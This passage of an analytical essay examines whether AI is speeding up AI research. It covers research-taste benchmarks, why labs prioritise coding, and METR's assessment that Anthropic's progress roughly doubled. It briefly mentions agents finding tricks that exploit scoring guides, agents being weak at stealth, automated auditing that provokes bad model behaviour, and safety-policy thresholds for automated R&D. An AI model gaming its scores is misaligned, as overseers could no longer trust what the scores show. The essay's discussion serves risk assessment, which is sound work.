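Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this matters by hiding the score on four of their tasks. The model still had a rough goal, but it had to build its own measure of progress. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Claude Opus 4.5. With so few tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts, who could see their scores, might also have done worse without them. The drops are still what one would expect if the models depended on quick feedback. Opus 4.5 often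 built its test from its own training data, and the results predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 more often looked for public data that resembled its guess at the hidden test's contents. Building a good measure is a research skill, and this evidence suggests the models are improving at it.

Models look less capable in tests where they have to choose before seeing any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) showed models pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which one experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60 percent of 92 pairs, against an estimated 77 percent for other researchers, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. However, nobody carried out the proposals, so the only standard is the researchers' opinion, and a model could disagree with them and be right. The researchers agreed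 with each other only 53 percent of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised that figure by having them talk through disagreements and by keeping only the judgments the researchers felt sure of.

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested how well AI agents could pick the best of their own research ideas. Six models each read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed small follow-up experiments, 415 in all. The agents ranked their own proposals before any were run. Other agents then attempted every experiment, and three AI models judged the results. The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of these were also unobvious and went beyond the original paper. An agent's top choice was the judges' favorite more often than a random pick would have been, but Kanke found no evidence that it was a better choice than the first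 experiment the agent had written down. No people took part, so the test doesn't show whether human researchers would rank such ideas any better.

Together, these tests suggest that the important difference is now between two kinds of judgment rather than between engineering and judgment. Models are good at judgments they can correct after an hour or a day, and much less reliable when they have to commit to an idea in advance. Most of the decisions that labs still keep for people require that kind of commitment. For sparse attention, today's agents could probably search well for the best variant once someone had set the budget and defined success. Tests with fixed scores don't measure whether agents can judge if the idea deserves a month of work or if a gain in a small model would hold in a large one. They also don't measure whether agents would notice that the score is misleading, which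 matters more as agents get better at raising it.

Anthropic argues that these omissions may matter less than they seem, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a lab has a reason to train first for the skills these tests measure.

The tests don't show that any lab deliberately trained its models to choose experiments well. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that labs may not yet train directly for this skill, and that it may have improved as a by-product of general progress. The multiplier closely follows the models' scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability, which fits that suggestion. Since December 2025, though, the multiplier has risen more than three times as much per index point as before. This could be because a lab began training its models for research, or because the measure becomes more sensitive as models approach the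 experts' level.

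## Strategic choice or ease of learning? Comparing labs and tasks

A model may be good at a skill because its developer worked hard on it, or because the skill improves readily with almost any training. Jaffe and Sherburn ran into this problem with one skill, choosing experiments, but it applies to the whole capability profile, meaning which tasks AI systems do well and which they do badly. One model's test scores can't separate strategic choice from ease of learning. Comparing labs and tasks is more useful, because the two explanations imply different results.

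### What each explanation predicts

If labs' choices matter more than ease of learning, labs with different priorities should produce models with different strengths. A lab that neglects coding should fall behind, then start to catch up after it moves staff and chips to coding. And if labs choose partly to automate their own research, skills that help with research but are hard to sell should also improve.

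If ease of learning matters most, different labs' models should become good at the same things in roughly the same order, because the labs hire from the same pool of researchers and use much the same training methods. Skills whose results are hard to check should lag at every lab, however much the labs want them.

Both explanations predict that AI will be good at coding, and some invented numbers show why its lead over other skills settles nothing. Let the return on a lab's effort be

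return = ease × (market value + research value)

where ease runs from 0 to 1 and the two values run from 0 to 10. The last column of the table gives the return for a lab that cares only about sales, so its research value is zero.

| Skill | Ease | Market value | Research value | Return | Return without the research motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding | 0.8 | 5 | 5 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| Code for AI chips | 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 4.9 | 0.7 |
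| Legal work | 0.3 | 6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Research taste | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Coding ranks first with or without the research motive, even though the motive doubles its return. AI being better at coding than at law therefore doesn't show whether the lab wanted help with its research. Code for AI chips is more informative, because it ranks above legal work if the lab has the research motive and below it otherwise. This code consists of small programs, called kernels, that do a neural network's arithmetic as fast as a particular chip allows.

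Research taste has the highest research value in the table but ranks last because so little of the effort spent on it turns into skill. If all four skills had an ease of 0.5, taste would rank first with 5.5 and coding second with 5.

The share of effort a lab puts into coding can also be misleading. If a lab divides a fixed budget in proportion to these returns, coding gets 51 percent with the research motive and 61 percent without it, because the motive also draws effort toward chip code and taste. So a lab that spends nearly everything on ordinary coding looks more like a company seeking sales than one automating its research.

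The formula is crude. It leaves out the overlap between skills, even though training a model in ordinary programming probably improves the chip code it writes. It also treats ease of learning as fixed, when labs can sometimes change it.

### Labs with different priorities

In April 2026, according to The Decoder, Google's own researchers thought Anthropic's coding tools were better than Google's, and OpenAI was also scrambling to catch up with Anthropic. Google is a far larger company, with its own chips and an enormous private codebase, so the ease of training coding skills can't fully explain why it was behind. Anthropic was most likely ahead because it put more of its effort into coding, and did so earlier.

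Google's staff had no reason to flatter a competitor, so their opinion is good evidence of a lead. They may have been judging the whole product, though, including how it searches files and recovers from errors. Anthropic may also have found better training methods that it hasn't published, in which case its lead would be partly due to skill or luck.

Even if Anthropic's priorities explain its lead, its motive may have been commercial, because programmers were among its best customers. Meta said it was building coding agents mainly for its own research, but it never led the field.

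Google's results before the April reallocation fit the ease-of-learning explanation better. An engineer at Google DeepMind said the company had failed to prioritize Gemini's coding in the summer of 2025. That November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and reported that it solved 76.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 problems built from real software bugs, up from 59.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the same comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 77.2 percent, or five more problems than Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 solved 76.3 percent. Six days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and widened the gap to nearly five percentage points, but Google had still made a large gain in a skill that, according to the engineer, it had not prioritized.

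A shift in training methods across the industry may explain why models improve at coding even at labs that focus on something else. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of general capability grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. The acceleration began around April 2024, roughly when reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were on the rise and labs were focusing more on reinforcement learning. These methods work best on problems with checkable answers, such as writing code that can be tested, so they will probably improve coding at any lab that uses them.

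Anthropic's lead is compatible with Google's good score if the labs perform similarly on short tasks but not on long ones. An experienced programmer could fix most of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified within an hour, and each comes with tests that define success. The team Google formed in April works on long tasks with less clearly defined goals. Practice on such tasks costs more and it is less obvious how to score them, so a lab probably gets good at them only if it decides to.

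The evidence from after April is thinner. Gemini 3.5 Pro still trailed rivals in coding, but Google had probably made many decisions about that model before the new team existed. By autumn, DeepMind staff were asking for an allowance to use a Gemini 4 model, which is consistent with the reallocation having worked.

But other labs' models also improved over the same months, so a better Gemini doesn't by itself show that the reallocation worked. Suppose Gemini completed 40 percent of a set of long programming tasks in March and 65 percent in October, while a rival that didn't change its priorities went from 50 to 70 percent. Gemini gained 25 points, but Google could have expected about 20 of them without the new team. Only the remaining five would be evidence that the reallocation helped, and even those could come from an unrelated improvement in Gemini.

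### Skills with few outside buyers

Google and Anthropic differ in too many ways for a clean comparison. Comparing tasks within AI research avoids some of this problem, because the same lab wants to automate all of them for much the same reason. The tasks below matter greatly to a frontier lab and have a small market outside the AI industry.

| Task | How a lab could check the result | How well agents do it |
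|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Compare the agent's warnings with the faults that occurred | 79 percent success at OpenAI |
| Code for AI chips | Time the program and compare its output with that of a slower, correct one | Better than every human expert on one kernel task in 2024 |
| Model-serving code | Run it on many chips under realistic traffic | 25 percent success at OpenAI |
| Planning research | Wait for months, then guess what another plan would have achieved | People still do most of it |

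EconoTimes reports the two percentages as OpenAI's estimates for agents working without help. The chip-code result comes from RE-Bench, in which one agent wrote a faster kernel than any of METR's human experts did. Coding agents were not yet a significant business at the time.

Agents do best on the tasks that are easiest to check, as we would expect if they improve fastest where learning is easiest. The labs' preferences can't explain this pattern. A lab would surely value an agent that reliably chose the right research program more than one that watched a training run overnight, but labs have only the second kind.

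Neither explanation easily accounts for agents' weaker results on model-serving code. Labs would profit from better serving code, and its speed is easy to measure, so agents might be expected to write it as well as they write kernels. The difficulty may be that realistic tests require too much hardware. A single chip can time a kernel in seconds, but a serving system handles thousands of requests of different lengths at once, and some faults appear only under heavy load. Practicing on a real system would tie up many chips for each attempt. The serving tasks may also just have been harder.

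Solving OpenAI's own debugging problems is another skill with high research value and hardly any market. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that GPT-6 fails some problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. OpenAI cares enough about this skill to have built a private test for it, but that evidently hasn't been enough to make its models reliable.

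The successes are more ambiguous than the failures because a good general coding agent may already be able to do much of the work on kernels and run monitoring. Good results on these tasks would be strong evidence that labs want to automate research if each task needed its own training.

A model deliberately trained in a research skill should be better at it than its general coding ability would predict. If two models fix the same share of ordinary bugs but one writes much faster kernels, its lab probably trained it on kernels. TasteVal found that models' skill at choosing experiments rose faster than their general capability, though the way it measures that advantage might explain the result.

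### The case for ease

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's 2023 alignment program before he moved to Anthropic, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing a program to pass a complete set of tests, has a result that someone can check against a clear standard. Deciding which safety problem deserves a year of work is a fuzzy task. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines fuzzy tasks as those that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Adding reviewers doesn't correct a shared bias. If every reviewer overrates elegant ideas, a hundred reviewers will overrate them just as five would, and so will a model that learns from their ratings.

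Leike's best evidence that ease of learning matters comes from Anthropic, where he works. In *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that Anthropic's research on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems on work they can't easily judge) focused on hard fuzzy tasks for much of 2025 and didn't make much progress. His team doesn't really know why. Their best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which they have labels (recorded answers to train or test against) don't benefit from reasoning, so techniques that improve a model's reasoning don't help.

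This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether wanting a skill is enough to get it. Anthropic wanted the skill, assigned researchers to it for months and made little progress. But a research project is much smaller than the effort a lab puts into coding, and Leike gives no figures. Anthropic might have done better if it had put as much effort into fuzzy tasks as into programming.

METR found a similar pattern when it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between February and March 2026. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), when progress is easy to verify, agents complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, such as rebuilding existing software, finding security holes and making programs faster. Agents did significantly worse at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. METR drew on six benchmarks, eight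 open-ended challenges and what the companies disclosed about their own use of agents.

Some of this contrast may come from labs' choices. Labs have good reasons not to teach their models stealth, so weakness there is little evidence of how hard it is to learn. Weakness in strategic judgment is better evidence that ease of learning matters, because labs could use that skill in their research and sell it to almost any business.

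MirrorCode, a test from METR and Epoch AI, shows how hard it is to separate strategic choice from ease of learning. An agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Current agents can do this for programs that would take a person weeks, and they perform better on MirrorCode than on METR's main collection of tasks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's speculation that this is because MirrorCode tasks have a precise, checkable specification "and/or" because AI companies already train on similar tasks. The first reason corresponds to ease of learning and the second to strategic choice, and METR doesn't say which matters more.

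The same essay tries to answer this question statistically. Its author had GPT-5.4 inspect the tasks in METR's collection and score each on about 25 properties, most of them yes-or-no, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score and whether the task resembles what labs probably train on. The author then compared these properties with how much better or worse than expected four models did on each task. If a model's time-horizon curve predicts 60 percent success on a two-hour task and the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, the task is 20 percentage points easier for that model than its length suggests.

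Only one of the properties predicted these differences, which was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. Its effect was barely significant, and only on one of three measures. This is weak evidence against the ease explanation, because a program can grade every task in METR's collection, which left no fuzzy tasks to compare with the crisp ones.

The author guesses that agents are strong on tasks close to their training and on tasks where they can improve a score in small steps. Whether small improvements are possible depends partly on the task, but how close a task is to an agent's training depends on what the lab chose to train on. This explanation therefore again mixes ease of learning with strategic choice.

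Published benchmarks may also make AI capabilities look more even across tasks than they are. *Benchmarking real work* argues that benchmarks contain too few fuzzy tasks and might therefore overstate what agents can do on long projects. Benchmark designers need a reliable way to grade results, just as labs need a reliable reward for training, so the skills that are hard to train are also underrepresented in the tests.

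Chan and colleagues make a similar argument about AI research as a whole, which they think may well be automated before most other work. It is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and AI companies have unmatched data and expertise on their own workflows. Automating AI R&D would also give a company a major competitive edge.

Most of the reasons on this list concern ease. The competitive edge is a motive, and it combines research with revenue, since faster research matters to a company largely because of what it can sell later. Expertise partly fits the explanation from Toner and colleagues' workshop that developers improve what they know best, without necessarily planning to. Chan and colleagues don't estimate how much each reason contributes, but their forecast doesn't require it because all of the reasons support the same prediction.

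They also explain why fast feedback is becoming more important. Models have relied heavily on text from the internet, but after 2028 new text will probably appear too slowly to sustain even today's pace of progress. Labs have got around this in math and coding with verifiable rewards. AI research can work the same way, because an agent can quickly test whether a change helps. Biology may have to rely on feedback that is slower, noisier or more expensive. An agent that runs two-hour experiments one after another can see twelve results in a day, while a laboratory that grows cells for two weeks per experiment sees 26 in a year.

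OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, who co-wrote the paper, know firsthand how their companies do research, but they also have an interest in people believing that automated research is close. Still, the paper is hard to dismiss as promotion by the labs, because several of their co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, work at universities and have spent years warning about the dangers of AI.

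### How a lab can make a task checkable

The best reply to this is that labs partly decide how easy a skill is to learn. Programmers built compilers and test suites for their own use long before language models existed, but a lab can pay for equivalent tools for other skills.

Leike gives several examples from alignment, including the measure Wen and colleagues used for weak-to-strong supervision. Anthropic measures how well a model behaves through automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behavior from the model and another judges the transcript. Leike calls this method very imperfect but the best alignment measure available, and it has been useful for improving Anthropic's models. He suggests that in other areas, researchers could write a detailed scoring guide, let agents optimize against it and revise it whenever the agents find a trick, until cheating becomes harder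 than doing something interesting.

Anthropic did much the same in its August 2026 project on correcting misbehavior in models. It turned the vague goal of making a model safer into ten specific failures, with benchmarks that Claude could use while it worked. It then tested Claude's methods on benchmarks Claude had never seen, and checked that the corrected models had kept their abilities, because a model that refuses every request would look very safe. Claude found a fix for all ten failures. People had to do a good deal of research design, but only once, before Claude could start.

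Ordinary work can supply more such tasks. *Benchmarking real work* proposes that engineers save a copy of the code and a rough description of the goal before they begin a job. When they finish, an AI system turns the record into a precise specification and a list of conditions for an AI judge. Because the engineer has just done the job, checking the list takes much less time than grading an unfamiliar task. A frontier lab has a steady supply of suitable jobs, and many of the resulting tasks would be about AI research because that is what its staff do.

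The earlier example shows how the research motive could lead a lab to make a skill easier to learn. Suppose a lab can build tests that raise the ease of research taste from 0.1 to 0.3. For a lab with the motive, the return rises from 1.1 to 3.3, a gain of 2.2. For a lab interested only in sales, it rises from 0.1 to 0.3, a gain of 0.2. If the tests cost 1, only the lab that wants to automate its research will build them. A few years later, an observer would find good tests and a model that did well on them, and might conclude that the skill had always been easy to learn.

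How far this can go depends on why a task is hard to check. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to treating all such tasks as one natural group, and a reader's comment on it predicts that tasks that are merely expensive to check will be automated much sooner than the others. A lab with enough chips can find out whether a change to a model's architecture still helps at a hundred times the size by training the larger model. But there may be no agreed answer to whether a line of research is important, however much the lab spends. Research taste includes both kinds of question, so money could probably improve some parts of it and leave others nearly unchanged.

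Fuzzy judgment is also hard to confine to a few tasks. *Scalable oversight at Resolution* points out that even a long "crisp" task requires it throughout, because an agent writing a new program has to decide how to organize the code, what to plot and which patterns to mention. A test suite covers few of these decisions. A lab's agents can therefore score very well on research engineering and still leave out a strange result that a good researcher would have noticed.

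When Anthropic published its weak-to-strong project in April 2026, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research isn't very crisp and takes research taste to evaluate. He said the team had pointed its agents at this problem because progress on it would let agents work on fuzzier problems, where people can give only weak supervision. Anthropic chose the problem for strategic reasons, but ease limited its options, so it started with a task that has a clear score.

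Labs may be able to get most of the benefit of automating research without automating the decisions that depend on taste. Leike says these decisions take up a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research, so automating all the machine-learning engineering would let researchers get much more done even if models still lacked taste. A lab that reasons this way has little reason to wait for its models' judgment to improve before training them in engineering.

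### Which data would decide the rest

Ease of learning explains the broadest patterns in what models can do. It explains why coding came before most professional work at every leading lab, why Gemini kept improving at coding while Google neglected it, and why planning still lags although every lab wants it. Strategic choice is needed to explain Anthropic's lead on long programming tasks, since Google had access to much the same methods. Choice probably also determines which difficult skills become easier to learn, because somebody has to pay for the tests.

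It is still uncertain how much labs' choice to prioritize coding and machine-learning engineering came from wanting to automate research. The best evidence would come from chip code, run monitoring and research debugging, because sales give labs little reason to train models on these tasks. So far, though, nobody outside the labs can tell whether a model's skill at them comes from deliberate training or is a by-product of general coding skill. A lab could find out for itself quite cheaply by training two copies of a model, leaving the AI research tasks out of one copy's training, and comparing the copies on the work its researchers do. If they performed about equally well, the research skills would be a by-product. A large difference would show that the skills came from training on those tasks, and the amount of computing used for that training would show how much the lab was willing to invest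 in them.

Current proposals for reporting wouldn't quite supply this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, along with the share of research contributions that come from AI. Those figures would be very useful for judging how fast research is going, but the share of training computation that goes to each kind of task would be more informative about the labs' motives. Ideally, these shares would be dated, so that outsiders could see whether labs started training on AI research tasks before or after coding agents began to sell.

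A comparison across companies would also help, and METR has been in a position to make one. It had access to the four companies' internal models from February 16 to March 16, 2026, only weeks before Google formed its coding team, so it could have provided a good baseline for Gemini. But METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it tried not to invite salient comparisons of the companies' capabilities, partly because its work depends on good relations with them. It also let the companies redact or anonymize their private information. METR tentatively plans a similar exercise for late 2026. If it gave the newer models the same long programming tasks and published the results by company, outsiders could see whether Gemini had gained on its rivals since Google changed its priorities.

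## Whether AI has sped up AI research

If labs made their models good at coding partly to speed up their own research, that research should be going faster by now. METR, which had tested four companies' internal models in the spring of 2026, spent the late summer and autumn inside Anthropic to find out whether it was. Its assessment, published on November 5, is the most thorough outside evidence on the question, although the public can read only part of it.

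Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but it accepted free tokens from Anthropic and used them mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models. METR did see those models' benchmark scores and, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, figures on pre-training and reinforcement learning and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model.

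### Nearly two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index. *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes that index as combining many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability together. A plain average wouldn't work because old models were never tested on the newest benchmarks and new models get almost everything right on the oldest. Suppose model A scores 90 percent on an easy benchmark and 30 percent on a hard one, while model B is tested only on the hard one and scores 60 percent. Both average 60 percent, but the index places B well above A.

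The speed of progress is then the number of points that Anthropic's models gain per month. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as a baseline and estimates that scores have since grown 1.9 times as fast (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, models that used to gain 12 points a year would gain about 23. Progress across the industry had already sped up around April 2024, near the start of the baseline, according to Epoch AI's own index.

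The confidence interval covers the uncertainty within one method of analysis. When METR tried other methods, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, in which case some of the apparent gain since October 2025 isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which would make the combined figure a poorer guide to Anthropic's own progress.

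METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) attributes this judgment to most of the METR staff involved, so it may not have been unanimous. The judgment is unlikely to be wishful thinking because, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

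The estimate also depends on models that the public can't test. The scores of newer internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. They also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz points out that one could make that argument from the released models alone.

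### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's pace has doubled, AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace. METR thinks other factors probably mattered more when the acceleration began in late 2025. This is plausible because much of the growth in researchers' use of agents came only in 2026.

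Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. A lab can improve its models by training them with more compute even if its researchers discover nothing new. But labs were already using more compute each year before October 2025, so compute could explain the acceleration only if its growth had sped up. METR had Anthropic's own figures for each area of training, whereas outsiders have to guess how much compute went into each Claude model.

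With training compute ruled out, the acceleration could still have causes other than AI, such as a larger staff or a run of good ideas. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of it to AI, according to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the full version. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also notes that METR cited no decisive evidence about the cause.

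Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It told METR that it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a credible reason, since rivals could use an account of what speeds up Anthropic's research. METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk and to list the important evidence it could not discuss. It says some of the redactions are hard to describe without revealing what they protect. Mowshowitz says the missing material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks, and he takes METR to be implying that its full case is stronger than the public one. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have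 to rely mainly on METR's judgment for the 80 percent figure.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gives AI too much credit. Besides the compute that trains a finished model, a lab needs research compute, which runs the experiments along the way. If AI lets researchers produce more ideas and test code, the lab has good reason to give them more chips as well. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization:

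software progress is proportional to (labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes research labor four times as productive and the lab also quadruples its research compute, progress is four times as fast, with labor contributing a factor of about 2.1 and compute a factor of about 1.9. Splitting the credit by the exponents on labor and compute gives AI 55 percent of what METR attributed to it, or 44 percent of the whole acceleration. This is why Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

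Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, points out that METR's argument about training compute doesn't answer this objection. But the objection assumes that extra research compute costs the same however much a lab already uses, when in practice a lab must buy more chips or take them from training and customers. Barlark reports that AI's share would return to 80 percent if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Tadepalli also calculates what a sensible lab would have done, which is not evidence of what Anthropic did.

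Even if Tadepalli is right, AI may be responsible, in the ordinary sense of the word, for more than 44 percent. Anthropic would have expanded its experiments because AI had made more of them worth running, so without AI much of the extra compute might have been used for something else. A lab deciding whether to train better research agents cares about the total gain, though it also has to count the cost of the chips.

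### Just under a factor of two

Anthropic had published its own estimate three months earlier, in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to Benzinga (2026), the company wrote in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company had become less confident in this assessment because its most concrete tests were saturating, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to show further improvement.

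METR read a less definite private version of the same report. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of the company's leading indicators. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers than "less than two".

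The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because the acceleration threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is a factor of two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra compared the assessment with the policy and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the acceleration threshold. Earlier that week, the company had told investors only that it might soon cross it. The August wording was defensible as a best guess, but it reassured the public more than Anthropic's private analysis supported.

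In May, METR (2026) had already criticized the same section of Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as negative. It still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low because other evidence had appeared since the report, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone.

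### Why fourfold output doesn't mean fourfold progress

Some of Anthropic's researchers report gains much larger than twofold. In March 2026, the company asked 130 research staff to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was fourfold. The question excludes work that people take on only because AI has made it easy, so the answers should be lower than a simple count of output would give. Anthropic still expects that the true gain was somewhat smaller, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition or their own biases.

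Redwood Research considered a fourfold gain very unlikely. It explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic was indifferent between its present situation and one in which its technical staff had no AI but worked four times as fast, not only when coding but also when thinking, writing and holding meetings.

Cotra argues that researchers must speed up by much more than a factor of two for research progress to double, because their labor is one input among several. Suppose a lab's models improve by 6 units a year, with 3 from more training compute and 3 from better methods. To reach 12 units while training compute still supplies 3, better methods must supply 9, three times as much as before. Cotra estimates a factor of 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because METR's results are uncertain.

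Finding better methods takes experiments, which need both labor and chips. If these matter equally and the lab has no additional chips, progress in methods grows with the square root of labor. Tripling progress then takes nine times the labor, so Cotra's range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9 when measured in labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work to find. To allow for this, Cotra guesses that AI must now be speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold.

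If the staff poll were right and researchers worked four times as fast, the same arithmetic implies that they would find better methods twice as fast. Total progress would then be 6 + 3 = 9 units a year instead of 6, so the models would improve only one and a half times as fast, or less than that if good ideas became harder to find.

AI has not sped up every part of the work. At Anthropic, agents now produce code faster than staff can review it, and employees come up with more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. A researcher who works four times as fast as before may still have to wait for a reviewer or for chips.

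By the autumn, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold with internal models, close to Cotra's tenfold. Her result depends heavily on the weights she chose, so the match does not strongly confirm it. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labor, tripling the progress in methods takes about seven times the labor instead of nine. It takes even less if Anthropic gave its researchers more chips, as Tadepalli expects. Kwa (2026), also at METR, started from the eightfold rise in merged code and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

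### Developers who misjudged their own speed

A trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 gives reason to doubt self-reports. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20 percent faster.

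The slowdown finding is out of date because it concerns tools from before agents could work alone for hours. The misjudgment is still relevant, and Anthropic cites METR's research on it as a reason to give its own poll less weight.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18 percent less time on tasks with AI (interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more), and the new recruits took 4 percent less (interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

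METR considers even these figures unreliable, and probably too low, because people had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it.

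Such choices can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has two tasks that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts one of them to two hours but doesn't help with the other. AI reduces the total from 20 hours to 12, a saving of 40 percent. If the developer submits only the task that AI didn't help with, the trial will show no saving. Developers who ran several agents at once also had trouble saying how long each task took.

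METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. The developers' reluctance to give up AI suggests they found it useful, but developers in the first trial also thought AI was helping when it was slowing them down.

In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR expected such a gap, since someone who gets through three times as many tasks has probably started on less important ones. Respondents also estimated, in retrospect, that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in a trial with a different group of people.

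METR's interviews at Anthropic are open to the same errors. The estimate of 1.9 comes from the models' test scores, so researchers' mistaken impressions of speed can't affect it.

### Faster progress on the tasks labs train for

Benchmarks, like current training methods, favor tasks with clear answers, and this bias is the main limit on METR's finding. METR therefore restricts its conclusion to well-specified tasks, and Lorica adds that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work.

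Part of the gain may therefore come from the labs' priorities. Suppose a lab's models improve by 10 units a year both on tasks with clear answers and on tasks without them. The lab then moves effort toward the first group and gets 15 units there and 5 on the rest. An index built only from tasks with clear answers would show progress speeding up by half, although the total hadn't changed. Some effect of this kind is plausible because Leike's team at Anthropic made little progress on fuzzy tasks during much of 2025. But METR saw how the company divided its training compute among areas, so it was better placed than outsiders to notice a large shift.

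AI research may also speed up unevenly. Agents are best at raising a score that somebody else has defined, so they should help researchers most with improvements that such a score measures. If so, the gains in METR's index could be real and mostly due to AI even if the models' judgment is improving no faster than before.

A lab can still benefit from that kind of progress, because much of research engineering consists of well-specified tasks. If METR is right, Anthropic now has a much stronger reason to keep training its models for this work than it had in 2024, when it could only hope for the gain. The acceleration came too late to explain why the company first prioritized coding, but it may explain why it still does.

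Test saturation may bias the estimate in the other direction, since an index that relies on old tests can understate recent progress. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report from METR's evaluations of public models that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

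## What theory says about a fast takeoff

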